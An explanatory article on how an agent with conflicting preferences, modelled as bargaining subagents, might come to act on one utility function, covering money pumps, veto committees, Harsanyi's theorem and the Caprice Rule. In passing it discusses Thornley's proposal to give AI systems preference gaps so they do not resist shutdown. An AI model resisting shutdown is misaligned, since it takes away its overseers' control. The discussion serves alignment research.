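# Internal bargaining among subagents as a model of how an AI's preferences become unified

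## What it means to treat an inconsistent agent as several subagents

Internal bargaining is a model of how an agent with conflicting preferences might come to act on a single goal. It treats the agent as several subagents, each with its own preferences, that bargain over what the whole agent should do. Economists model coalitions and public bodies in the same way, but their subagents are people, while those in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, are a modelling assumption. An AI system may come out of training with conflicting aims, and the model can help predict what it would end up pursuing.

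An agent prefers x to y if it would take x when it could have either. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An expected utility maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility under a single utility function, which is the usual formal meaning of "having one unified goal".

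Not all preferences fit a utility function. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) works from four axioms that together entail expected utility theory. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Independence and continuity constrain preferences between gambles. Subagents who vote by majority can produce cycles in the agent's preferences, which violate transitivity, while subagents who each hold a veto produce gaps, which violate completeness.

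### Cycles and majority votes

Gustafsson opens with a dean who offers a job candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (x), an associate professorship at $5,500 (y) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (z). The candidate prefers x to y and y to z, because prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, but prefers z to x because z pays a lot more. Starting with x, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap x for z, another $20 to swap z for y, and another $20 to swap y for x. After this series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and is willing to make the same trades again.

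A candidate who foresees the whole sequence can escape it by taking z and refusing the next swap, so Gustafsson constructs a version that works on people with foresight. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep x for a small fee and close the matter. If the candidate declines, the dean offers y. If the candidate declines again, the choice is between x and z. The candidate reasons backward from this last choice, where they would pick z over x. Declining y would therefore lead to z, and the candidate prefers y to z, so they would accept y. This means that declining the first offer would lead to y. The candidate prefers x to y by more than the fee, so they pay it, even though they could have kept x for free by declining the first two offers and then choosing x.

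Three perfectly orderly subagents can produce the same cycle. The example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives it for a population that splits into thirds. Here each third is one subagent:

| Subagent | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | x | y | z |
| Two | y | z | x |
| Three | z | x | y |

Subagents One and Three prefer x to y, One and Two prefer y to z, and Two and Three prefer z to x. Each subagent has transitive preferences, but if they decide by majority vote, the agent as a whole prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, like the candidate in the dean's office. A system that decided this way would be vulnerable to the same money pump, and so would have a reason to change how it decides.

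### Gaps and vetoes

Gaps in preferences look more benign. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) uses them to argue against a common reading of the "coherence theorems", results of the form "either a system maximizes some utility function, or it throws away resources". Wentworth's counterexample is an agent that chooses pizza. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and it prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. But if it has only pepperoni or only mushroom, it won't trade one for the other.

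No utility function over toppings gives this behaviour. If pepperoni had the higher number, the agent would trade mushroom for it. If the numbers were equal, the agent would swap in both directions as long as the swap was free. Yet the agent loses nothing. Every trade it accepts takes it to something it prefers, and since its preferences contain no cycle, no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with less money. (Wentworth calls such preferences "consistent" for this reason, gaps included. Gustafsson disagrees with the wider moral, and holds that completeness has a compelling money-pump argument too.)

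Because the agent's preferences contain no cycles, we can still number the pizzas in an order that respects every preference: cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, both 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function, because it predicts correctly wherever the agent has a preference and makes no prediction elsewhere. But cheese 0, mushroom 1, pepperoni 2, both 3 respects the agent's preferences equally well. Each ordering is a completion, a full ranking that keeps the agent's existing preferences and adds one between pepperoni and mushroom. Nothing in the agent's behaviour favours one completion over the other, so picking one assumes a hidden preference that the agent may not have.

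Wentworth's alternative is to model the agent as a committee of two. One member cares only whether the pizza has pepperoni, the other only whether it has mushroom, and the committee makes a change only if neither objects. Both members accept adding either topping to a plain cheese pizza. The pepperoni member objects to switching from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member objects to the reverse. The committee behaves exactly as the agent does, including keeping whichever topping it already has.

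A veto committee, unlike a majority, can never return to a state it has left if it only makes changes that leave no member worse off and at least one better off. Each change raises the sum of the members' utilities, and the sum was lower in every earlier state.

The committee's lack of preference between pepperoni and mushroom is a preferential gap rather than a tie. The standard test is whether the pair stays unranked when one option gets slightly better or slightly worse, since the smallest improvement would break a tie. Suppose the mushroom pizza also comes in a version with a free drink, and both members like drinks a little, though less than their favourite topping. An agent that was indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom would have to prefer mushroom with a drink to pepperoni. The committee doesn't, because the pepperoni member still objects to giving up its topping for a drink.

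Treating every unranked pair as equally good can also leave an agent worse off. Such an agent will swap mushroom with a drink for pepperoni, and then pepperoni for mushroom without a drink. It loses the drink through two trades that each looked harmless, both of which the committee would refuse.

### How many members the committee needs

The pizza committee has two members because the pizzas fit on a two-dimensional chart, where each coordinate is one member's utility. Plain cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1). The agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when it is at least as high on both coordinates and higher on at least one. A single coordinate would not be enough, because pepperoni and mushroom would then have to be either ranked or tied.

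Wentworth claims more generally that any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options have a chart like this in some number of dimensions. Mathematicians call the smallest such number the order dimension, and it equals the size of the smallest committee that behaves like the agent. If there are infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite too.

The number of members needed depends on how the gaps relate to one another. Suppose an agent chooses among pizzas with four possible toppings and prefers one pizza to another only when it has all the same toppings and at least one more. The agent has a gap between a pizza with only olives and a pizza with everything except olives, because neither has all the other's toppings, so some member must rank olives-only higher. That member can't also rank onions-only above everything-except-onions. Everything-except-olives includes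 onions, so it ranks at least as high as onions-only, and everything-except-onions includes olives, so it ranks at least as high as olives-only. Olives-only would then rank above itself. The same holds for any two toppings, so each topping needs its own member, and four toppings need four members.

Order dimension determines how many members are enough, but different committees of that size can fit the same behaviour. The pizza agent, for example, can also be modelled as a committee in which each of the two members likes both toppings. One assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to mushroom, 2 to pepperoni and 3 to the pizza with both toppings; the other swaps the values for mushroom and pepperoni. This committee gives the same verdicts on the four pizzas as the one whose members each care about a single topping.

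The two committees can choose differently when gambles are involved. Suppose the agent holds pepperoni and can trade it for a 90% chance of both toppings and a 10% chance of plain cheese. The member who cares only about pepperoni values the gamble at 0.9 and pepperoni at 1, so it objects. In the other committee, both members value the gamble at 2.7, while one values pepperoni at 2 and the other at 1, so both agree to the trade. Choices under uncertainty can therefore reveal things about the subagents that choices between certain outcomes do not. Wentworth left uncertainty out and called the extension to it "a wide-open problem", but economists had already solved most of this problem for agents whose preferences stay fixed.

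### The economists' version

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962) later developed a parallel theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

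Aumann looked for a single utility function that assigns a higher value to whichever option the agent prefers. This is Wentworth's weak utility function, extended to gambles. Both functions rank pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody can recover the agent's preferences from them. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under stronger versions of the Archimedean assumption (roughly, that no difference in value is infinitely larger than another).

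Interest later turned from one function to a set of them. The result that most people now cite comes from Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates it and extends it. A lottery here is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The agent's preferences have to meet three conditions:

- They are transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
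- They satisfy independence. Take two lotteries p and q and mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Then p is at least as good as q exactly when the mixture containing p is at least as good as the mixture containing q.
- They are continuous. If p stays at least as good as q while both change by smaller and smaller steps towards some limit, the comparison still holds at the limit.

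Completeness is not on the list. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q ⇔ E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. In other words, the agent's preferences are the unanimous verdict of a committee of expected utility maximizers. If U has a single member, the preferences are complete and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. If the members disagree about some pair of lotteries, the agent has a gap there.

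Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved this for finite sets of outcomes, and for certain infinite ones under a stronger continuity condition. Leonetti showed that, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, it also holds when the set of all outcomes is countably infinite but can fail when that set is uncountable. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar boundary in a more abstract setting. A machine with finite memory can tell only finitely many outcomes apart, so the exception hardly matters for it. A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes independence rather than deriving it from the avoidance of losses. It also describes preferences that do not depend on the agent's history, while Wentworth wanted to cover systems such as markets, where past trades have shifted wealth between the members. So the theorem does not prove Wentworth's conjecture about uncertainty.

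The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. If the agent has to supply its own, dropping completeness lets its subagents disagree about facts as well as values. Nau (2006) showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that the agent then corresponds to a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world where it occurs. A stronger axiom is needed to reduce this to a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. Subagents represented by such pairs could agree about what is worth having and still veto each other's plans because they expect different things to happen.

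### How much the preferences reveal about the subagents

Leonetti's uniqueness result shows exactly how much we can infer about an agent's subagents from all of its preferences between lotteries. Any set of utility functions that represents those preferences can be expanded by multiplying its members by positive numbers, adding constants, summing the results, and including the limits of all these operations. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they expand to the same larger set.

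Two consequences matter for bargaining. First, the agent's preferences do not determine the number of subagents. Take a committee of A and B and add a member whose utility is the sum of theirs. The new member agrees whenever A and B both agree, so its veto never changes the outcome, and the agent's choices cannot reveal whether it is there. Second, if the committee is just A and B and their tastes differ, the agent's preferences determine each member's utility function except for its zero point and unit.

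The units are a bigger problem. Multiplying all of B's utilities by a hundred changes none of the vetoes, so the agent's preferences contain no information about how much a unit of A's utility is worth in units of B's. The committee can act without this exchange rate, but anyone who wants to merge A and B into a single utility function has to get one from somewhere else.

The theorem guarantees that a committee of subagents could produce the agent's choices, but it doesn't show that the subagents are real. Leonetti says the same mathematics could describe a decision maker unsure of its own future tastes, a group of people, or a car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Only the group contains parties that could literally negotiate. Wentworth bets that an AI that scanned a human brain and calculated its preferences would find something closer to several negotiating optimizers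 than a single optimizer, but this is a conjecture about brains, and the theorem lends it little support.

### The bargaining problem

Modeling an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change explains why the agent keeps its current option. The model doesn't determine what the agent will choose when it has to change and the members want different things. It also leaves out deals in which one member gives way now in return for something later, or signs a contract that settles in advance the choices on which the members disagree. Economists study such deals as bargaining problems.

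Take an AI agent with two subagents, A and B, and three plans it could carry out:

| What happens | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 10 | 0 |
| Plan Q | 6 | 3 |
| Plan R | 0 | 6 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The feasible set contains every pair of expected utilities that A and B could reach together. It includes the pairs produced by the three plans and by lotteries between them. For example, a fair coin flip between P and R gives A an expected utility of 5 and B an expected utility of 3. The disagreement point, here (0, 0), is what each subagent gets if they reach no agreement. The feasible set and the disagreement point together make up the bargaining problem.

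A coin flip between P and R is wasteful because plan Q, which gives A 6 and B 3, is better for A and no worse for B. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes at which neither subagent can gain unless the other loses. In the example, it runs in straight lines from R to Q and from Q to P. A coin flip between Q and P, worth 8 to A and 1.5 to B, lies on it.

The subagents can reach the frontier by unanimous agreement, but they can't move along it, because any such move makes one of them worse off and that subagent vetoes it. P, Q and R are therefore unranked against each other, just like pepperoni and mushroom. To choose among them, the agent needs a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome given the feasible set and the disagreement point.

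Alternatively, the subagents could merge into one utility function, a weighted sum of their utilities. With both weights at 1, the totals for P, Q and R are 10, 9 and 6, so the merged agent carries out P. If A's weight stays at 1 and B's rises to 1.5, the totals are 10, 10.5 and 9, and the agent carries out Q. If B's weight rises to 3, the totals are 10, 15 and 18, and the agent carries out R. Equal weights are neutral only relative to the units in the table. Writing B's utilities as 0, 9 and 18 would describe exactly the same preferences, but equal weights would then select R instead of P.

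So the same two subagents, with the same preferences and the same three plans, could arrive at any of at least three different unified goals, or at none if they keep vetoing each other. Does such an agent end up with one goal? If it does, are the weights set by the bargaining rule, by what each subagent gets without a deal, or by the order in which they reach agreement?

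## The view that subagents merge into a single utility maximizer

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, thinks that capable subagents end up with one goal. Subagents that keep vetoing each other's plans miss gains they could have shared, and Soares expects subagents that care about those gains to find a way to get them. Wentworth had used the pizza committee to argue the opposite, but came to agree with Soares after debating him.

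### A side payment between Alice and Bob

In 2023 Soares published a stylized dialogue retelling the conversation. Wentworth's side starts with a market in which Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms. An outsider offers the market two trades. In the first, Alice gives up one pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second.

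Outsiders can't exploit such a market through a series of trades, because whoever stood to lose would refuse. But if the market had taken both trades, it would have two more peppers and just as many mushrooms. Wentworth argued that avoiding exploitation and taking sure gains are separate standards. Systems that outsiders can exploit lose out under competition, but he saw no comparable pressure on systems that pass up sure gains. A group of agents could then go on indefinitely without behaving like a single agent.

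Soares replied that Alice and Bob would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. Each would end up with one more pepper, so neither would have a reason to settle for less.

This solution needs a way for Alice to pay Bob. Soares expects them to try hard to get one, but also argues that they can sometimes manage without it. Suppose they know they will face one of two equally likely trades. One brings Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain about half a million dollars, and neither has to pay the other.

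Wentworth had also noticed that a market's choices depend on who owns what. In one example, the market accepts 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms when Alice owns nearly everything, but refuses the same trade at the same market prices when Bob does. Soares answered that the market has preferences about who gets which goods, and that it looks inconsistent only if you consider just the total quantities.

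Soares conceded that the subagents' utility functions alone don't determine what the merged agent would want, because utilities have no common unit. Something else has to settle that, such as what each party considers fair. Soares also conceded that many existing systems leave gains unclaimed. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, will never negotiate over the body's energy supply, however much both might benefit. Soares's claim is about parties clever enough to notice such gains and motivated enough to pursue them, so it is more a prediction about advanced AI than a description of systems in general.

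### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) generalized Soares's reply. They were responding to a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to give AI systems lasting gaps in their preferences, so that the systems wouldn't resist being shut down. That safeguard may not last if agents have a reason to fill their own gaps.

The example has two subagents, named John and David after its authors, who must share a pizza:

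| Pizza | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David get three offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. They agree that sausage is best, that cheese is worst and that pepperoni beats mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, so John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

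Before the offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. On some evenings they now end up with anchovy instead of mushroom, and on some with pepperoni instead of anchovy. Their joint ranking no longer has gaps: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how likely each offer is. If they were far more likely to get a chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy, David would give up a lot of anchovy for little in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. When John and David sign, a random draw determines which vetoes they drop, and they set the odds so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy is the same as before.

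Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate these odds, but it isn't hard to do. Suppose John and David start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. The chances of each final pizza, out of 64, are:

| Final pizza | No contract | Both drop their vetoes | John drops his veto, David does so with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
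| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

The simple contract happens to benefit both of them, but it raises John's expected utility by 7/64 and David's by only 1/64. Under the randomized contract, the probability of anchovy returns to 9/64, and the only net change is that a probability of 3/64 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them values pepperoni one unit more than mushroom, so each gains 3/64.

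Because the contract holds anchovy constant, nobody has to know how strongly John dislikes it or David likes it. The contract replaces a pizza that both like less with one that both like more, which is an improvement whatever units their utilities are measured in.

### Strong incompleteness

The trick works whenever an agent's preferences are what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete, meaning there are three options x, y and z such that the agent prefers y to x but has no preference between z and either of them. In the example, x is mushroom, y is pepperoni and z is anchovy. A utility function that treats unranked options as equal can't represent these preferences, because it would have to give x and y the same utility as z while giving y a higher utility than x.

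Any preferential gap becomes strong incompleteness once the menu includes a slightly better version of one option, such as the mushroom pizza with a free drink. So the definition covers nearly all gaps that matter in practice.

The general proof has two halves. The first shows that strongly incomplete preferences always leave room for an improving contract:

1. With probability p, the agent adds a preference for z over x. With probability q, it adds a preference for y over z.
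2. The chance of ending with z rises smoothly as p rises and falls smoothly as q rises. When both are zero, it is what it was before the contract.
3. Set both to 1. If z has become more likely than before, keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0, z would be less likely than before, so somewhere in between its chance is exactly what it was.
4. If z has become less likely instead, keep p at 1 and lower q in the same way. (This was the case with the pizzas, where q came out at 2/3.)

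The contract leaves the chance of z unchanged and moves some probability from x to y, which the agent prefers. This shift can also affect which trades come next. Wentworth and Lorell expect these effects to be good on balance if the subagents value each option partly for what it can lead to, but they don't prove this.

The second half shows that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. The construction starts with each option in its own set and merges any two sets that have no preferences between their members, until no such pair remains. Any two of the resulting sets then have at least one preference between them, say for y in one set over x in the other. The agent must rank any other member x′ of x's set against y, because otherwise x′ would be unranked against both x and y, which is strong incompleteness. It can't prefer x′ to y, because it would then also prefer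 x′ to x, and the two are in the same set. So it prefers y to x′. Repeating this step shows that the agent prefers every member of y's set to every member of x's. The sets therefore form a single ranking, and numbering them from the bottom up gives the utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable because, as long as an agent has them, its subagents can all gain from another contract. The subagents stop contracting only when no strong incompleteness is left, and by then the agent's choices fit a utility function.

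The proof doesn't determine which utility function the subagents merge into. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and write that once the subagents can sign any contract they like, "all we have left is a bargaining problem". In the pizza example, if John is certain to drop his veto, any probability above 5/12 that David drops his makes both of them better off than having no contract. David wants that probability to be as low as possible, and John wants it to be 1.

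Even after the pair settle on a probability of 2/3, a random draw decides what they will want. Two times out of three, they rank pepperoni above anchovy. Otherwise David keeps his veto, and pepperoni and anchovy stay unranked, both above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell would count that as a tie, since it isn't strong incompleteness. But if the pizzeria offered pepperoni with a free drink, David would veto that too. Strong incompleteness would then return, and the pair would have a reason to sign a new contract.

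### Harsanyi's theorem

The pizza argument yields a ranking of outcomes, while an expected utility maximizer also has to rank gambles. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what form the utility function of a group must take if the group does this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an unusually clear account of the theorem. It has three premises:

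- Each member ranks gambles in accordance with the four axioms of expected utility theory.
- So does the group.
- If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also finds it better, the group prefers it. (Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the gambles turn out.)

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

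Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people who are dividing fruit. The same steps work for subagents A and B, whose utilities are 10 and 0 under plan P, 6 and 3 under plan Q, and 0 and 6 under plan R. Let U be the group's utility function, with U = 0 if they reach no agreement, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- First gamble: on heads they carry out Q, and on tails there is no agreement.
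- Second gamble: on heads they have a 60% chance of P, and on tails a 50% chance of R. Otherwise there is no agreement.

A expects 3 from either gamble and B expects 1.5 from either. Since neither subagent cares which gamble they take, the group can't care either, and the two must have the same expected utility:

½ U(Q) = ½ × 0.6 U(P) + ½ × 0.5 U(R), so U(Q) = 0.6 U(P) + 0.5 U(R).

If we write U(P) as 10a and U(R) as 6b, then U(Q) equals 6a + 3b, which is A's utility from Q times a, plus B's utility from Q times b. The same reasoning applies to any other plan, with the same weights. The premises require both weights to be positive but don't fix their sizes, so the group may still favour P, Q or R.

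People who find weighted sums unappealing often want to add something, such as a concern for equality between the members. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a blog post that applies the theorem to an AI acting for all of humanity, argues that an AI with such an addition could make choices that every person opposes. The same can happen with A and B. Suppose an agent cares about whichever subagent does worse, so it maximizes the expected value of the smaller of the two utilities. It can have either a coin flip between P and R or a one-in-three chance of Q and otherwise nothing. The coin flip always leaves one subagent with 0, so the agent values it at 0. It values the chance of Q at 1, and takes that. But A expects 5 from the coin flip and only 2 from the chance of Q, and B expects 3 and 1, so both subagents would have chosen the coin flip.

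The conclusion still holds approximately if the group violates the Pareto conditions slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows violations up to some fixed amount and shows that the group's utility function then differs from a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities by at most half that amount.

However, the theorem can't show that subagents will merge, because one of its premises is that the group already acts as an expected utility maximizer. Someone who expects the subagents to keep their vetoes will reject that premise.

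### Weights from the Pareto frontier

A geometric argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how the group ranks gambles. It requires only that the subagents can use lotteries and that they end up on the Pareto frontier, where no subagent can do better without another doing worse. *Proof of fungibility theorem* shows that any such outcome maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, with no weight below zero.

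On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, plan Q is at (6, 3). The points that are better than Q for both subagents lie above and to the right of it, and none of them is feasible because Q is on the frontier. The subagents can flip a fair or biased coin between any two outcomes, so the feasible region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region of points that are better for both is also convex. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. Here, one such line consists of the points where A's utility plus 1.5 times B's equals 10.5. Q is on this line and no feasible point is beyond it, so Q maximizes that sum among the feasible points.

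The slope of the line gives the weights. If A's weight is 1, then P is best when B's weight is below 4/3, Q when it is between 4/3 and 2, and R when it is above 2. In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor recommends learning the proof because it lets us work backwards from an outcome to each party's weight.

For a single choice, this proves very little. Subagents that picked Q by drawing lots would also have maximized some weighted sum, without having merged. The argument is much stronger for several choices. Suppose A and B face the same three plans twice, and each subagent's utility adds up across the two rounds. If they take turns, carrying out P the first time and R the second, A gets 10 in total and B gets 6. Carrying out Q both times would have given A 12 and B the same 6, even though each plan is on the frontier and taking turns looks fair.

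The waste arises because no single pair of weights would select both P and R. To avoid it, subagents have to agree on one policy that covers every situation they might face. The geometric argument then applies to whole policies, and the same weights govern every choice. This is probably the best reason to expect a merger, because it doesn't depend on any premise about what groups ought to prefer. A and B only have to notice that A could have had 2 more without B getting less.

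Where the frontier is flat, weights alone don't fully specify an agreement. A and B might agree on a fair coin flip between P and Q, which gives A 8 and B 1.5 on average. This maximizes a weighted sum only if B's weight is exactly 4/3, but P and Q then score equally. An agent with those weights could carry out P every time, which B would never have agreed to. A and B can solve this by tossing the coin before they build the agent. They then give B a weight of 1 if it lands heads, so that the agent carries out P, or 1.5 if it lands tails, so that it carries out Q.

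Commenters on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discussed this solution using a harder case. One AI wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Either would accept a 50% chance of getting its way, but neither would agree to an AI that was certain to make the other's product. One commenter proposed tossing a coin and then creating an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. Another agreed that this works but found it unsatisfying. The two AIs jointly prefer the lottery to both of its possible results, which an expected utility maximizer never does, so the final AI would not embody what the pair wanted.

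Both commenters have a point. The toss leaves a single maximizer, as Soares would predict. But its goal depends on the coin, so even someone who knew everything about the two original AIs could not have known that goal in advance.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that side payments make the whole frontier flat if each party has enough of some shared resource to pay for any move along it. If Alice and Bob care equally about each additional pepper, equal weights imply that they should accept both trades but don't determine how to divide the two peppers they gain, and any other weights would give both peppers to one of them. The same happens when two subagents divide a cake. So side payments, the mechanism by which Soares expects subagents to merge, also make the weights useless for deciding who gets what.

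### Objections

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. One is that the subagents, John and David, think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. For instance, if they hold a pepperoni pizza, they refuse to trade it for a mushroom one, even if many vegetarian neighbours would then gladly swap a sausage pizza for the mushroom. It is unclear why subagents this short-sighted would plan a contract so carefully.

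One answer is that the planning may happen outside the system. A designer, evolution or a neural network's training process could set the preferences of a system that then trades without looking ahead. This is quite plausible for AI, but the pressure to fill gaps then comes from training, so it's misleading to describe the result as a deal between subagents.

The other answer is to let the subagents always think ahead. Each then values a pizza partly by what they could later trade it for. These values change as time runs out or as news arrives about the vegetarians, so John and David would have to commit to a policy rather than a fixed ranking of pizzas. Far-sighted subagents may also need a contract less, and Thornley has replied that an agent that plans ahead can avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps in its preferences.

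A second weakness is that John and David have to agree on how likely the offers are. If they don't, there may be no odds for the random draw that both find attractive. Subagents who disagree can also gain by betting with each other. Suppose A is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow and B is 90% sure it won't. They could agree to carry out P if it rains and R if it doesn't. A expects 9 from this deal and B expects 5.4, so both much prefer it to Q. But no agent with fixed weights would choose this way, since it would carry out the same plan in any weather.

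*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* confirms that the problem is general. If the parties share their beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, but if their beliefs differ, the weights generally have to shift towards whoever predicts better. Subagents that disagree about the facts and want to avoid waste should therefore not merge into an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

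The argument also doesn't work if one of the trades can never happen. If nobody will ever offer John and David pepperoni while they have anchovy, David gives up nothing by dropping the veto and John gains nothing. A commenter on the post gave an example in which both would rather have John free and David dead than John in prison and David dead, and neither state is ranked against John dead and David alive. A contract like the pizza one would have to pass through that third state, which is impossible because the dead can't come back to life.

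Another commenter replied that a gap like this is harmless because it never affects a trade. That is true as long as circumstances don't change. But it means the pressure to fill a gap is only as strong as the expected loss from leaving it open. An AI could therefore keep gaps that never mattered in training, and those gaps could then affect its choices when it meets new options.

Another commenter doubted that randomizing captures the sure gain. In this example, the only trades offered are mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, and the second comes up three times as often as the first. To keep the chance of anchovy constant, John always drops his veto and David drops his with probability 1/3. Suppose one offer of each kind arrives, in that order. The pair could go from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer, but two times out of three David's veto stops them at anchovy.

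The reply was that the proof shows only that some contract improves on strongly incomplete preferences, so that keeping them is a dominated strategy, and that better contracts may exist. This answers the objection logically, but it is less reassuring as a prediction, because it gives no procedure for subagents to reach a contract they can't improve on. In the commenter's example, John ends up with anchovy, which he likes less than the mushroom pizza they had, and would have reason to regret signing.

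If the argument is right, it should also apply to markets. Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent, meaning a single utility maximizer whose choices match those of the market as a whole. Wentworth and Lorell object that if these economists were right, they could get rich. Where a market has gaps in its preferences, its traders are missing out on a gain they could share, and an intermediary could draw up the contract and keep part of the gain.

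One possible answer is that the contract takes more resources than it yields. A commenter who made this point added that contracts can fail even when they take no resources, citing a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. It shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, there may be no way to guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain. Subagents would avoid this problem if they could read each other's utility functions. Otherwise, they may leave some of their gaps open for as long as closing them takes more resources than it yields.

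## The view that gaps in preference can last

Wentworth and Lorell's argument starts from a case in which John and David sometimes end up with mushroom pizza when they could have had pepperoni. Elliott Thornley, whose safety proposal they were criticizing, replied that this loss comes from the rule the pair follow when they have no preference, not from the gaps themselves, and that a better rule would prevent it without closing any gap. Sami Petersen later proved a general version of this reply.

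### Two money pumps

John and David's pizzas are enough to show the two sequences of trades on which the dispute turns. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and anchovy is unranked against either. In the single-souring money pump, the agent starts with pepperoni:

```
Pepperoni
├── keep it ................... ends with pepperoni
└── swap it for anchovy
    ├── keep it ............... ends with anchovy
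    └── swap it for mushroom .. ends with mushroom
```

An agent that picks arbitrarily whenever it has no preference could make both swaps and end up with mushroom, which it likes less than the pizza it started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of pump in 1997, and *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses it as part of the case for completeness. Unlike the dean's candidate, who preferred to accept each trade, this agent isn't forced to lose, because it could have kept either pizza without going against a preference.

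The single-sweetening money pump runs the other way:

```
Mushroom
├── keep it ................... ends with mushroom
└── swap it for anchovy
    ├── keep it ............... ends with anchovy
    └── swap it for pepperoni . ends with pepperoni
```

If the agent keeps the mushroom pizza here, it misses out on a pepperoni pizza that it could have got in two swaps.

John and David's veto rule passes the first test but fails the second. In the souring pump, John refuses to give up pepperoni for anchovy, so they keep the pepperoni. In the sweetening pump, John refuses to give up mushroom for anchovy, so they can never swap anchovy for pepperoni.

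Thornley proposed what he called the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson had devised for agents with several probability functions. The agent looks at every sequence of trades open to it and rules out any whose result is worse, by its own preferences, than the result of another. Then it picks arbitrarily among the rest. In both pumps this rules out ending with mushroom, because pepperoni is available, and leaves a free choice between pepperoni and anchovy:

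| Rule | Possible results of the souring pump | Possible results of the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Pick arbitrarily at each step | Pepperoni, anchovy or mushroom | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni |
| Veto | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Caprice | Pepperoni or anchovy | Anchovy or pepperoni |

To follow the rule in the souring pump, the agent must remember what it turned down. Once it has swapped pepperoni for anchovy, it must refuse mushroom because it prefers the pepperoni it gave up. Refusing would go against its preferences only if it preferred mushroom to anchovy. But then it would also prefer pepperoni to anchovy, so both possible results of the first swap would be worse than pepperoni. An agent that looked ahead would never have made that swap.

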